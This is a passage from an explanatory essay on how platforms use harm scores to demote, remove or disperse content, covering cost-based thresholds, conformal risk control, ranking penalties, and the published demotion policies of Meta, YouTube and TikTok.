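Whether 18% is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged posts. Suppose again that a missed harm counts as a loss of 20 units and a wrongful demotion as a loss of 1. Doing nothing results in a loss of 500 × 20 = 10,000 units. Demoting every flagged post results in a loss of 1,990 units from wrongful demotions and 1,000 from the 50 harmful posts the classifier missed, a total of 2,990. Demotion is clearly better than doing nothing, even though more than four in five of the demoted posts are harmless.

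Removal is much harsher on the author. If a wrongful removal does 40 units of harm, removing every flagged post results in 80,600 units, about eight times as much as doing nothing. Removing every flagged post would be better than doing nothing only if a wrongful removal did less than about 4.5 units of harm.

Human reviewers could correct only some of the mistakes. At these rates, X's roughly 400 million posts a day would generate nearly 10 million flags, about 8 million of them wrong.

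This comparison is too kind to demotion, because some people will scroll far enough to see a demoted post. Suppose demotion prevents only half of the harm, while removal prevents all of it. The expected costs for a post with harm probability p are then:

- leave it alone: 20p
- demote it: 10p + (1 − p)
- remove it: 40(1 − p)

Leaving the post alone is the best option when its harm score is below about 0.09, demotion is best from there to about 0.80, and removal is best above that. In the running example, the admiring clip of the beating has a harm score of 0.6, so it moves down the feed but stays on the platform. The news report has a score of 0.05 and keeps its place, whereas the simpler threshold of 0.048 would have demoted it. A less effective measure needs a higher threshold because it does less good for the same risk of unfairness.

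These thresholds apply to each post's own probability of being harmful, not to the average across all flagged posts. When 18% of flagged posts are harmful, many of those close to the cutoff can be much less likely than that to be harmful, and some may be better left alone.

### Cutoffs chosen by convention

A cutoff of 0.5 is often just a default, as it is in scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. The documentation page *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* warns that this default is probably not the best choice for a given task. A cutoff of 0.5 treats flagging a harmless post and missing a harmful one as equally bad, which few people would accept if the harmful post encourages suicide.

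Researchers also borrow cutoffs from each other. In *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse*, Bin Zia, Castro and colleagues (2025) used Perspective to score 219,577 posts from 50 of the independently run servers that make up the social network Mastodon. They counted a post as harmful if any of six scores was above 0.5, which they called a common choice in the literature. By that standard, 7.48% of the posts were harmful. At a cutoff of 0.8, which they also took from earlier research, the share fell to 2.71%, so almost two thirds of the posts counted as harmful at 0.5 no longer qualified.

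The choice of cutoff mattered little in that study, because the researchers were testing a method of training classifiers and got similar results with both. But a platform that made the same change would act on far fewer posts.

Counting a post as harmful if any one of several scores is too high also means wrongly flagging more harmless posts. If each of six scores wrongly flagged 2% of harmless posts, and the errors were independent, about 11% of harmless posts would be flagged at least once.

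Experiments on live platforms need a cutoff too. A trial on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor used a cutoff of 0.70, and a field experiment on X required a post to express at least four of Jia and colleagues' eight attitudes. Such cutoffs can work in an experiment, but a result from one cutoff doesn't show that a stricter or looser one would have done worse.

### Fixed thresholds on Bluesky

Bluesky publishes its moderation labels, so outsiders can study what its thresholds miss. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) examined 10.6 million labels that the service applied to posts in 2025. They also checked 1,000 random posts by hand and judged 27 unsafe. Bluesky had labelled six of those 27, a somewhat larger share than Majumdar and colleagues found.

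Bluesky labels most sexual and graphic images automatically. A commercial classifier from Hive gives each image 128 scores for specific things it might show, such as blood, underwear or self-harm. Bluesky's program, Automod, then compares only 16 of those scores with fixed thresholds. For example, a self-harm score of at least 0.96 triggers the self-harm label, and a sexual activity score of at least 0.90 triggers the "porn" label.

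To find out why this system misses harmful images, Singh and colleagues took 336 posts that Bluesky had labelled and searched 40 million posts for the most similar unlabelled image to each. They then ran both sets through Hive's classifier and the published Automod rules. The rules flagged 93% of the labelled posts, so they were a good stand-in for the live system. They flagged only 47 of the 336 unlabelled posts. Two annotators checked the other 289 and agreed that 36 were unsafe.

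In 22 of those 36 posts, a relevant score was at least 0.55 but below the threshold. Scores for visible underwear were typically 0.07 or 0.08 below a threshold of 0.98. Self-harm scores typically fell 0.21 short, at about 0.75. Hive's classifier had detected something in these images, but Automod treats a score of 0.75 the same as a score of 0.10.

For the other 14 posts, no score that Automod uses came close to its threshold. Hive's classifier gave all 14 a high score for "general suggestive" content, with a median of 0.979, but Automod has no rule for that category. Lowering the existing thresholds would not have caught these posts.

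The thresholds are also hard to reconcile with the cost-based rule. By default, Bluesky shows posts with the self-harm label behind a warning and hides posts with the "porn" label. A warning is the milder measure, so it should normally have the lower threshold, especially when the harm is more serious, but the self-harm threshold is higher than the "porn" threshold. This may be justified because a score of 0.96 for self-harm could mean something quite different from 0.96 for sexual activity, since nothing guarantees that Hive's scores are calibrated for Bluesky's posts.

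The study doesn't settle whether Bluesky should lower its thresholds. That depends on how many harmless posts have scores in the same range as the 22 near misses, and the annotators did not agree that any of the remaining 253 similar posts were unsafe. The published rules date from April 2024, and Bluesky may have changed them since. As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, fixed rules have the advantage that people can inspect and explain them.

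### Conformal risk control

The cost-based rule needs calibrated scores and agreed costs, and a platform may have neither. The platform can instead set a limit on the share of unwanted items in people's feeds, then use past data to find a threshold that keeps to this limit. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for doing this with a mathematical guarantee, even if the scores are badly calibrated. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to recommender systems.

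In this method a higher score means a safer item. The score might be the predicted probability that a user will not flag a video, and the system recommends only videos with a score of at least λ. Raising λ makes the filter stricter. The procedure has four steps:

1. The platform sets aside data on n users whose reactions it already knows. This is the calibration set.
2. For each possible λ, it works out the list of recommendations that each of these users would get.
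3. It calculates each user's risk, R(λ), which is the number of items in the list that the user flagged divided by the number of items in the list. The average over all n users is R̂(λ).
4. It chooses the lowest threshold that meets this condition:

λ̂ = inf{λ : n/(n+1) · R̂(λ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α}

Here α is the limit the platform has chosen, and "inf" means, roughly, the smallest value that qualifies. If the assumptions below hold, the expected risk for a new user is at most α.

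Suppose a platform wants at most 1% of recommended videos to be unwanted (α = 0.01) and has data on 999 users. The condition becomes 0.999 · R̂(λ) + 0.001 ≤ 0.01, so the measured risk can be at most about 0.009. If every list has 20 videos, the 999 lists contain 19,980 videos, and users can have flagged at most 180 of them. Without the correction, the limit would be 199.

The extra 1/(n+1) allows for the new user, whose reactions nobody knows yet. At worst, this person flags everything, which is a risk of 1. The formula adds this worst case to the 999 real users and requires the average risk for all 1,000 to stay within the limit. If the new user is no different in kind from the others, they are equally likely to be any one of the 1,000, so their expected risk is also within the limit.

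The correction matters most in small samples. With a 1% limit, the measured risk would have to be zero in a sample of 99 users but could be as high as 0.99% in a sample of 9,999.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The calibration users and the new user are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. This fails if the new users, or the videos available to them, differ systematically from those in the calibration set.
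- The risk for each user is always between 0 and 1.
- Making the filter stricter never increases any user's risk. (The risk must also be right-continuous, a technical condition on how it jumps as λ changes.)
- The strictest possible threshold keeps every user's risk within the limit. An empty list would do this if the platform counts its risk as zero.

The method doesn't determine what α should be. Somebody still has to decide whether 1% is acceptable, and for some harms it plainly isn't. The guarantee also doesn't limit false positives, so a platform could satisfy it by showing people almost nothing. Choosing the lowest qualifying threshold is meant to prevent this.

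### The test on Kuaishou

De Toni and colleagues tested the method on one month of 2022 data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with more than 300 million daily users. The data record when people tapped "Do not recommend" or "Report", and the researchers counted either as flagging a video. They studied only users who had flagged at least one video, about 29% of those in the data. Further filtering left 7,601 people.

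Even these users rarely flagged anything. About 60% flagged fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the videos they saw, and 96% flagged fewer than 1 in 100. They watched about the same proportion of a video whether or not they flagged it, so watch time alone would have been a poor guide to what they wanted to avoid.

The main experiment included 5,657 users and 117,695 videos. Each of four models was used in turn to score the videos for the filter, and another model then ranked the remaining videos by predicted watch time to make lists of up to 20.

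The researchers compared two ways of handling videos that failed the filter. The "remove" strategy drops them, which can leave a short list. The "replace" strategy substitutes videos that the user has already seen and didn't flag. Users flagged 0.11% of these repeated videos on the second viewing, usually ones they had skipped or barely watched the first time. The researchers therefore used a video as a replacement only if the user had watched at least some of it before.

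Both strategies kept the measured risk at or below the target with all four scoring models. They differed in what they did to the rest of the list:

- Removal often cut more than the target required. As the target became stricter, the quality of the ranking fell sharply because few videos were left.
- Replacement kept the ranking quality higher, although it still declined.
- Both strategies lost some videos that people would have wanted to see.
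- When the researchers allowed any unflagged repeat as a replacement, including videos that the person had skipped, the risk exceeded the target.

Two of the scoring models were trained on people's flags as well as their positive reactions, but they needed more replacements than the two trained without flags. De Toni and colleagues think flags were too rare for the models to learn much from them. The guarantee can hold even with a poor scoring model, but users get a worse list.

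The experiment replayed old data, so no Kuaishou user saw the new lists. It gives no evidence on whether people would be happier with them or get bored with the repeats.

### Limits of the guarantee

De Toni and colleagues argue that removing items can't increase the risk, but this assumption is doubtful in this application. The risk is the fraction of items in the list that a user would flag, and removing harmless items makes the list shorter. If a user would flag 1 video in a list of 20, the risk is 5%. If a stricter filter removes 10 harmless videos and leaves that one, the risk rises to 10%.

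A stricter threshold can increase the risk. In the paper's example, one of four items is unwanted, and it has the highest score. With no filter, the risk is 25%. A stricter threshold removes the three harmless items first, which raises the risk to 100%. Replacing the removed items reduces the problem by keeping the list the same length, but a stricter filter can still replace a harmless video with an unwanted one.

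This matters because the guarantee depends on the assumption. Angelopoulos (2026) warns in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* that the standard method can fail arbitrarily badly when a stricter setting sometimes increases the risk. De Toni and colleagues attribute the problem to the order of the items, but they mention a standard repair in a footnote. It replaces the risk at each threshold with the highest risk at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but may make the filter much stricter than necessary.

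A platform can also keep the original rule and accept a weaker guarantee. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, calculated how far the expected risk could exceed the limit when a platform chooses from a fixed number of candidate thresholds. The excess is at most on the order of √(log m / n), where m is the number of thresholds and n is the size of the calibration set. With 100 thresholds, the bounds are:

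| Calibration users | Largest possible excess | Highest expected risk if the limit is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.6 percentage points | 6.6% |
| 10,000 | 1.8 percentage points | 2.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.6 percentage points | 1.6% |

These are worst cases, and the Kuaishou results stayed within their targets. But for a limit as low as 1%, a calibration set of a few thousand users is far too small to rule out a serious overshoot in this way.

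Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee limits only the average risk. If 5% of users get lists with four unwanted videos out of 20 and everyone else gets none, the average risk is 1%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit that the average is also taken over possible calibration samples. An unlucky sample can produce a threshold that is too lax for everyone until the platform recalculates it. Small risks also add up over many items, so a person who watches hundreds of videos a day may still see several unwanted ones.

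The Kuaishou test measured what people flagged, and people rarely flag harmful videos they enjoy. A platform could therefore meet a 1% limit on flagged videos while showing a lot of harmful material to people who like it. The same mathematics works with other labels, so trained raters could label the calibration lists using a rubric for harm instead. The guarantee would then apply to harm as the rubric defines it, but any labeling mistakes would carry over into it.

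The risk measure also does not account for position. An unwanted video in first place counts the same as one in twentieth place, although many people never scroll that far.

People who flag a lot have a disproportionate influence on the threshold. De Toni and colleagues divided users into those who flagged fewer than 1 in 1,000 videos and those who flagged more. The threshold was the same for everyone, and the frequent flaggers pushed it up, so the system removed or replaced more videos than necessary for people who rarely flagged.

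De Toni and colleagues suggest calculating a separate threshold for each person who has provided enough data. But with a 1% limit, no threshold can satisfy the formula's condition for a user with fewer than 99 past lists, even if that user never flagged a video.

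## What the ranking does with a harm score

Once each post has a harm score, the platform can either keep harmful posts out of the feed or lower their ranking by an amount that enough predicted engagement can offset. The choice matters most for harmful posts that are also popular, since these would reach the most people if the ranking ignored harm.

### Four formulas

In this table, e is a post's predicted engagement and h is its harm score.

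| Method | Rule |
|---|---|
| Exclusion | Show a post only if h is below the threshold t, and rank the remaining posts by e |
| Multiplication | Rank posts by e · (1 − h) |
| Subtraction | Rank posts by e − λh |
| Cap | Maximise average engagement while keeping average harm at or below a limit H |

Exclusion is a hard limit, like the label filters in X's feed.

A platform can multiply a post's engagement score by one minus its harm score, so a post with a harm score of 0.6 keeps 40% of its engagement score. It can also use other factors, such as 0.5 for every post above a harm threshold. Multiplication can fail if ranking scores can be negative, as X's weighted sum can, because halving a score of −0.04 raises it to −0.02 and moves the post up the ranking.

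Subtraction puts a price on harm. With λ = 0.5, the platform gives up half a unit of engagement to avoid one unit of harm. (This λ is a penalty weight and has nothing to do with the threshold λ in conformal risk control.)

A cap limits the total amount of harm instead of setting how much weight harm gets against the ranking's other goals. If the harm scores are calibrated, a limit of H = 0.01 allows, on average, at most one harmful post per 100 views.

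### The three posts again

In the running example, the admiring clip (A) has engagement of 0.9 and a harm score of 0.6, the news report (B) has 0.6 and 0.05, and the village fair (C) has 0.5 and 0.01. The last column of the table shows what happens if clip A goes viral and its engagement rises to 1.2, above the top of the original scale.

| Method | Order when A's engagement is 0.9 | Order when A's engagement is 1.2 |
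|---|---|---|
| Engagement alone | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Exclusion at 0.5 | B, C | B, C |
| Multiplication by 1 − h | B (0.570), C (0.495), A (0.360) | B (0.570), C (0.495), A (0.480) |
| Subtraction with λ = 0.5 | A (0.600), B (0.575), C (0.495) | A (0.900), B (0.575), C (0.495) |
| Subtraction with λ = 1 | B (0.550), C (0.490), A (0.300) | A (0.600), B (0.550), C (0.490) |

At λ = 0.5, the clip still leads narrowly. It ties with the news report when 0.9 − 0.6λ = 0.6 − 0.05λ, which gives λ = 0.3/0.55, or about 0.55. Above that value, the news report comes first, and above about 0.68, the clip also falls below the village fair.

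Even with λ = 1, subtraction lets the clip take the lead once it goes viral and its engagement rises from 0.9 to 1.2. The penalty stays at 0.6, so a popular enough post can always overcome it. Under multiplication, the penalty grows with engagement, from 0.54 to 0.72 in this case, and the clip would need engagement above 1.425 to lead. It could still reach that level, so only exclusion keeps it out in every case.

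The drawback of that certainty is an abrupt cutoff. At a threshold of 0.5, a post with a harm score of 0.49 keeps its full ranking score and a post at 0.50 disappears, although the model isn't accurate enough to distinguish them reliably. Under multiplication or subtraction, a small error in the harm score changes the ranking score only slightly.

### How a cap becomes a penalty

Suppose the platform fills the top place in its feed thousands of times a day and can give each post a share x of those views. It wants to

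maximise Σ eᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ hᵢxᵢ ≤ H

where the shares add up to 1. If H is 0.16, the best solution gives the clip 20% of the views and the news report 80%. Average harm is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16, exactly at the limit, and average engagement is 0.66.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to move the limit into the formula, multiplied by a number λ called the Lagrange multiplier, which can't be negative:

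L = Σ eᵢxᵢ − λ(Σ hᵢxᵢ − H) = Σ (eᵢ − λhᵢ)xᵢ + λH

The last term, λH, is the same whatever the platform shows. For a given λ, the platform therefore maximises L by giving the views to the post with the highest e − λh. This is the subtraction formula, with the multiplier λ as its penalty weight.

The right λ makes the feed just meet the cap. In this example the platform shows both the clip and the news report, so their penalised scores must be equal, which happens when λ is about 0.55. λ is also the rate at which average engagement rises as the cap is loosened, so raising H from 0.16 to 0.17 would add about 0.55 × 0.01 = 0.0055. With a cap of 0.6 or more, the clip could take every view without breaking the limit, so λ would be zero.

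A platform can find λ without solving the equations, by raising the penalty whenever measured harm is above the cap and lowering it whenever harm is below.

If the platform fixes λ instead, the penalty stops matching the cap as soon as the posts change. When the clip's engagement rises to 1.2, a capped system still gives it 20% of the views, and the multiplier doubles to about 1.09. A platform that had fixed λ at 1 would put the clip first for everyone, raising average harm in the top place to 0.6.

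A penalty also can't divide the views between tied posts. The clip gets all of them if the penalty is slightly below the value that produces the tie, and none if it is slightly above. To reach the 20% share, the platform needs a separate rule, such as choosing between the two posts at random with the right odds.

The equivalence can fail if the platform has to pick a single post for everyone. Suppose post D has engagement of 0.65 and a harm score of 0.3. Under a cap of 0.3, D is the best choice, because the clip breaks the cap and the news report has less engagement. But no penalty weight λ puts D first, because D outranks the clip only if λ is above 0.83 and outranks the news report only if λ is below 0.2. Such gaps usually matter little when a platform spreads a cap over a very large number of posts and views.

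Like the limit in conformal risk control, the cap applies only to an average, so harmful items can still be shown. Even at H = 0.06, the best solution gives the clip about 2% of the views. If nobody should see a certain kind of material, the platform has to exclude it first and use a penalty or a cap only for what remains.

### Reordering a feed with a language model

All four formulas use a number for each post's harm. Oak and colleagues tested a method that needs only comparisons. An LLM compares two posts at a time and either picks the harmful one or labels both harmless. A post gets a point each time the model picks it, and the system ranks posts from fewest points to most. Harmless posts should all score zero, so they don't lower each other's rank.

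The method doesn't use engagement. It works like subtraction with a very large λ, because no amount of engagement can move a post the model has marked as harmful above an unmarked one. It also keeps every post in the list, so a person who views the whole list sees the same harmful posts as before, but later.

Oak and colleagues built 20-item lists from a collection of labelled YouTube videos, with 10% to 50% of each list harmful. They ran the method mainly with GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, and gave it three kinds of instructions: a bare request to pick the harmful item, a request with a definition of harm, and a request with examples. To choose varied examples, they clustered harmful videos and took the most typical one from each cluster. For comparison, they sorted the lists by the harm scores of Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service.

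The table gives the average share of harmless videos among the first five:

| Share of harmful videos in the list | Original order | OpenAI's moderation service | LLM with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| 50% | 74.8% | 78.7% | 86.1% |

The LLM did best, but the figures for the original order don't fit the experiment as described. If the researchers drew the videos at random and 10% were harmful, about 90% of the first five should have been harmless before any reordering. If half were harmful, the share should have been about 50%. Taken literally, the LLM's 90.5% is no better than a random shuffle of a list with 10% harmful videos. The comparison between methods may still be valid, since they all reordered the same lists, but the size of the improvement over the original order is doubtful.

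The amount of computation is another obstacle to comparing posts in pairs. A list of 20 posts has 190 pairs, and the model judges each pair in both orders to reduce the effect of which post comes first, so it makes at least 380 comparisons. A harm score takes far less computation because it can be stored and reused for every viewer.

### Changing the links between videos

A harmless video can lead to a harmful one, and a penalty on single posts does not account for this. *Reducing Exposure to Harmful Content via Graph Rewiring* (Coupette, Neumann and Gionis, 2023) treats recommendations as a network in which each video links to those suggested after it. Its algorithm, Gamine, replaces a small number of these links.

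Their model of a viewer is simple. After each video, the viewer either leaves, with a fixed probability, or follows one of the links at random. Exposure is the total harm the viewer can expect to meet before leaving. If P is the table of probabilities of moving from one video to another, and c is the list of harm scores, then the exposure from each starting point is

(I + P + P² + P³ + …)c = (I − P)⁻¹c

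The terms count the harm in the first video, the second, the third and so on. The identity matrix, I, stands for the video the viewer starts with.

Changing one link among the three posts can greatly reduce a viewer's expected exposure. Suppose the news report (B) links to the admiring clip (A), both A and C link back to B, and half of all viewers leave after each post. Someone who starts with the news report has an expected exposure of 0.47. If the platform makes B link to the village fair (C) instead, the figure falls to 0.07. All three posts stay up, and anyone who looks for the clip can still watch it.

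Replacing a link reduces exposure only when the new destination leads to less harm than the old one, counting everything the viewer may watch afterwards. The gain is larger when more viewers pass through the video containing the link. Finding the best set of replacements is NP-hard, meaning that no known efficient method always succeeds, so Gamine makes the one replacement that reduces exposure most, recalculates and repeats. This approach achieves at least 63% of the greatest possible reduction under certain conditions, including that the network has enough videos from which no chain of links leads to anything harmful.

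The most interesting version requires each video's recommendations to stay nearly as relevant as they were. It reverses the cap problem by minimizing harm for a given standard of relevance instead of maximizing engagement for a given amount of harm. The 63% guarantee doesn't cover this version. On YouTube networks with several hundred thousand links, Coupette and colleagues halved exposure by changing 100 links, while keeping the recommendations at least 95% as relevant as the originals.

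This suggests that a few well-chosen changes can achieve a lot with little downside. But the simulated viewers chose links at random, which real viewers don't do. A person who wants violent clips may skip a clip of a village fair and search for another beating. Modern feeds also build a new list for each person at each visit, so they have no fixed set of links to change.

### What platforms say they do

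Large platforms don't usually publish their penalties, but their policies show which method their approach resembles. Several of these policies have become looser since the start of 2025.

Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*, last updated in July 2025, describes content that the company moves down in everyone's Facebook feed. The demotion can vary with the classifier's confidence and how often the author has broken the rules. This is closer to lowering a post's score by multiplication or subtraction than to excluding the post. Meta doesn't give the size of any demotion.

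Facebook now reduces the reach of borderline content (sexually suggestive photographs, profanity, gory images and borderline hate speech) only for people it estimates would prefer not to see it. According to the change log in Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines*, the general rule ended in October 2023. Zuckerberg's original argument for demoting borderline posts was that people engage with them even when they dislike them. A personalised rule can address that problem if the system learns what people dislike as well as what they click, but it doesn't help when viewers like a post that harms somebody else.

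In January 2025 Meta announced that it was dropping most demotions of posts that its systems only predicted might break the rules, and that it would raise the confidence threshold for the rest. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* (2025) reported, from sources and an internal document, that Meta had also told its ranking teams to stop penalising misinformation in the United States. Meta's analyses had found that its classifiers could cut the reach of viral hoaxes by more than 90%.

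People disagree about how much Americans lost. Tech Policy Press' *To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation* argues that fact-checking was always too small to matter, citing an estimate of only 302 fact-checks in the US in January 2020. But until 2024 Meta also demoted posts still waiting for a fact-checker, so the demotions weren't limited to posts that had been checked.

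In July 2025 Meta removed fourteen more demotion rules, including rules on sensational health claims, posts by repeat offenders, posts with suspicious patterns of sharing, and unsafe reporting about suicide. The suicide rule separated careful coverage of a suicide from coverage that might encourage another, a normative distinction much like the one between reporting violence and glorifying it. Meta explained only one of the removals, saying that personalised ranking now handles comments that people are likely to report or hide.

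YouTube comes closest to a public cap. Its stated goal, on a page from June 2025, is to keep views of borderline videos recommended from channels a person doesn't subscribe to below 0.5%. YouTube also reports that its 2019 changes cut the time Americans spent watching such recommendations by 70%. When it announced its policy that year, it gave the example of a video promoting a phony miracle cure for a serious illness. YouTube asks outside evaluators to judge whether videos promote conspiracy theories or inaccurate information, then uses their consensus to build models that make these judgments at scale.

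Outsiders can hardly check either figure. The main difficulty, as Gillespie (2022) points out in *Do Not Recommend?*, is that YouTube defines the borderline category through its own attempts to identify such videos. Any video the classifier misses is left out of the total.

YouTube has loosened its removal rules, which leaves more videos for its recommender system to handle. In December 2024 it told moderators to leave up videos in the public interest if no more than half of the content broke its rules, up from a quarter, according to Engadget's *YouTube now allows more harmful misinformation on its platform*. In August 2025 it dropped its explicit ban on false claims about past elections, according to Duong (2025) in *YouTube allows claims of fraud in Brazilian elections*. YouTube continued to recommend borderline videos less after both changes, and it may now rely on this to limit the audience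 of videos it would once have removed.

TikTok relies on excluding videos from its For You feed, which recommends videos to people who may never have heard of their creators. An excluded video can still stay on the platform. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed in April, lists the subjects that can make a video ineligible for the feed, including disordered eating and body image, dangerous challenges, sexually suggestive material, graphic content, misinformation and gambling. Videos by anyone under 16 are ineligible whatever they show, so exclusion also protects young creators from strangers' attention.

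Two features of this system address problems in the formulas. Automated moderation can send a video to human reviewers once the video has many views, which is when it might be popular enough to rank highly despite a fixed penalty. TikTok also lets authors appeal when it makes a video ineligible.

The rules have become harder to follow, though. In September 2025, TikTok replaced its single list of ineligible content with details spread through its guidelines, according to BusinessGhana's *TikTok's new guidelines add subtle changes*. The April filing describes the September 2025 rules, but some of the details may have changed, since TikTok then announced another set for 24 September 2026, according to Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026).

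### The dispute over hidden demotion

People whose posts are demoted can easily mistake the demotion for a lack of interest. Gillespie calls the practice "reduction" and argues that it is a form of content moderation, even though platforms often assign it to their recommendation teams and describe it as quality control. YouTube announced its 2019 policy in a post about improving recommendations, alongside changes to deal with clickbait and repetitive suggestions.

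Gillespie drew on published policies and on background conversations with at least a dozen employees of five large platforms. He concluded that companies benefit from keeping reduction less visible than removal, since public attention would bring accusations of bias or secrecy. Readers can't check the conversations, but one of his examples is public. In 2021 Instagram gave users a setting to allow sensitive content, limit it, or limit it more. "Limit" was the default, which revealed that Instagram was already reducing such content for users who hadn't asked it to.

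Gillespie also questions Zuckerberg's claim that engagement always rises near the line. He regards it as a particular theory of taste, illustrated with graphs that only look mathematical. The theory is convenient for Facebook because it attributes the popularity of borderline posts to human nature, so the company can act responsibly without accepting responsibility for having promoted them.

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. The Reynolds Journalism Institute notes that Black creators on TikTok and LGBTQ+ creators on Instagram have complained of hidden restrictions, and argues that these restrictions most affect people who are already marginalised. The digital rights group EFF (2025) welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many errors, and mentioned reports that some of these errors had heavily suppressed LGBTQ+ content. These complaints don't show how common the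 problem is. Part of the objection to secrecy is that only the platforms have the data to compare the reach of similar posts by different groups.

Other users may also try to exploit the system by mass-reporting a video to get it restricted. In response to one such allegation, TikTok said that it acts on violations, not on the number of reports, and that it restored fewer than 5% of the videos it removed in the last quarter of 2025. That figure doesn't measure how often TikTok wrongly made a video ineligible for recommendation.

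A well-known case behind the fear of political misuse is from 2020, when Facebook reduced the distribution of news stories about a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, the son of the Democratic presidential candidate, for a few hours because it suspected a Russian operation. Zuckerberg later expressed regret, but according to Platformer the episode became a lasting grievance among Republicans. Platformer interprets Meta's decision to stop demoting misinformation in 2025 as an attempt to please the incoming Trump administration, which would mean that political pressure can end demotions as well as cause them.

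YouTube's history is also disputed. In September 2025, lawyers for its owner, Alphabet, told a congressional committee that the Biden administration had pressed the company about users' posts during the pandemic. The Democratic congressman Raskin (2025) wrote to YouTube that this statement read like a coerced confession and contradicted the testimony of 20 Alphabet employees. Both accounts involve politicians pressuring the company, but they differ on which politicians. If a company gives in by removing posts, users can see the gaps, but they can't tell if it changes a penalty weight instead.

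Defenders of demotion reply that every ranking demotes something, since no feed can show everything, and that no author has a right to a place near the top. They add that demotion does less damage than removal. Platformer borrows a distinction from the technologist Aza Raskin and argues that demoting hoaxes limits "freedom of reach" but not freedom of expression.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks demotion is wrong in itself, but a weaker defence of secrecy. Gillespie starts from the same premise, that recommendation always governs what people see, and concludes that the public should examine recommendation as closely as it examines removal. Ranking a post low because the company has judged it harmful also differs from ranking it low because readers prefer others. When the company judges a post harmful, it accuses its author of something, and the author may have an answer.

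Whether removal is harsher than ineligibility for recommendation depends on the author's audience. A newspaper with a million followers can still reach them without recommendations. For a new TikTok creator with no followers, ineligibility for the For You feed may be almost the same as removal, except that removal makes it obvious what has happened.

Platforms can be open about at least some of their methods for reducing a post's reach. Reddit "quarantines" whole communities by keeping their posts out of searches and recommendations for non-members, and Gillespie finds it more open about this than YouTube or Facebook are about their reductions. Exclusion is the easiest method to explain, because a post is either eligible or not, and the platform can tell the author which rule applied. A continuous penalty is harder to explain because it affects so many posts. With λ = 0.5, even the sober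 news report on the beating loses 0.025 from its score, and notifying authors of every deduction that small would be pointless. A platform could instead notify authors when the penalty costs them more than a set share of their expected views, but someone would have to choose that share, and the platform would have to estimate how many views the post would have received without the penalty.

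## Harm from repetition and harm to particular people

When we apply a harm threshold to single items, we assume that each item does its harm alone and harms everyone about equally. Suppose someone watches 200 short videos in an evening, 60 of them about weight loss. Each of the 60 may score far below the threshold, even if together they do harm. Even a few could be dangerous to a viewer recovering from anorexia, although the same videos would merely bore most people.

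In *A comparison of the TikTok algorithms belonging to individuals with eating disorders*, Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024) analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 healthy people. They looked for four kinds of video relevant to eating disorders: videos about appearance, dieting and exercise, and "toxic" videos similar to pro-anorexia content. A rule applied to each video separately can catch the toxic ones, but no platform would ban every video about exercise.

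A recommender can show one person thousands of sad videos in two weeks. Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American, killed himself in February 2022. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) reports that TikTok's internal review found he had viewed more than 7,500 videos in the two weeks before. About 73% had themes of sadness or personal struggles, and 10% broke TikTok's rules against normalising suicide or self-harm. Even if every rule-breaking video was also a sad one, the rules allowed more than 4,700 of the sad videos he saw, so perfect enforcement of the rules on single videos would have left most of the sad ones in his feed. Nobody can tell from these figures what part the videos played in his death, or how far he watched them because he was already unhappy.

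### Limits on a sequence

A platform can limit repeated exposure with a rule about the sequence of items. The simplest allows at most m items on a theme in any n consecutive items. With m = 2 and n = 20, the viewer in the example would see at most 20 weight-loss videos out of 200, instead of 60.

The system can enforce this after it has scored and ranked the candidates:

1. A classifier labels each candidate with its theme.
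2. To fill the next place in the feed, the system takes the highest-ranked candidate that the person hasn't seen.
3. If the candidate is on a limited theme, the system counts how many of the last n − 1 items were on that theme.
4. If there were already m, it skips the candidate and tries the next one. The skipped item stays available for later.

Suppose the limit is one weight-loss video in any three consecutive videos, and the ranking starts with three weight-loss videos (W1 to W3) followed by four football videos (F1 to F4). The viewer gets W1, F1, F2, W2, F3, F4, W3.

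A window forgets abruptly, since an item stops counting as soon as it leaves the last n. A decaying sum of exposure fades gradually:

Eₜ = γEₜ₋₁ + xₜ

Here xₜ is 1 if item t is on the theme and 0 if it isn't, and γ is a number slightly below 1. The system skips any item that would push exposure, E, above a harm threshold B. With γ = 0.98, exposure halves after about 34 videos on other subjects. In the long run, the theme's share of the feed can't exceed B(1 − γ), which is 10% if B is 5. If weight-loss videos always ranked highest, the viewer would get five in a row, then about one in every eleven, or 22 in the first 200 videos. The platform can also let x vary, so that a video about crash dieting adds 1 and a low-fat recipe adds 0.2.

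Both rules limit content to a share of what someone watches, so heavy viewers can still see a lot of it. A 10% limit would have allowed 750 sad videos among the 7,500 that Nasca viewed, or more than 50 a day. To limit the amount as well, a platform could make its measure of exposure decay with time instead of with each new video.

The themes need careful boundaries. If dieting, exercise and body comparison each have their own 10% limit, 30% of a feed can still be about having a better body. Classifier errors are also more damaging than they first appear, because when the system skips a labelled weight-loss video, it shows the video with the next-highest predicted engagement. For this viewer, that may well be a weight-loss video the classifier missed.

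### What TikTok and YouTube disclose

TikTok calls its technique dispersion. When it announced tests in December 2021, the company said that some content "may be fine as a single video but problematic if viewed in clusters", as quoted by Tom's Guide. Its examples were extreme dieting or fitness, sadness and breakups. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) reports that by 2025 the themes covered by dispersion included borderline extreme dieting and fitness, adult nudity and sexual activity, and mental health narratives.

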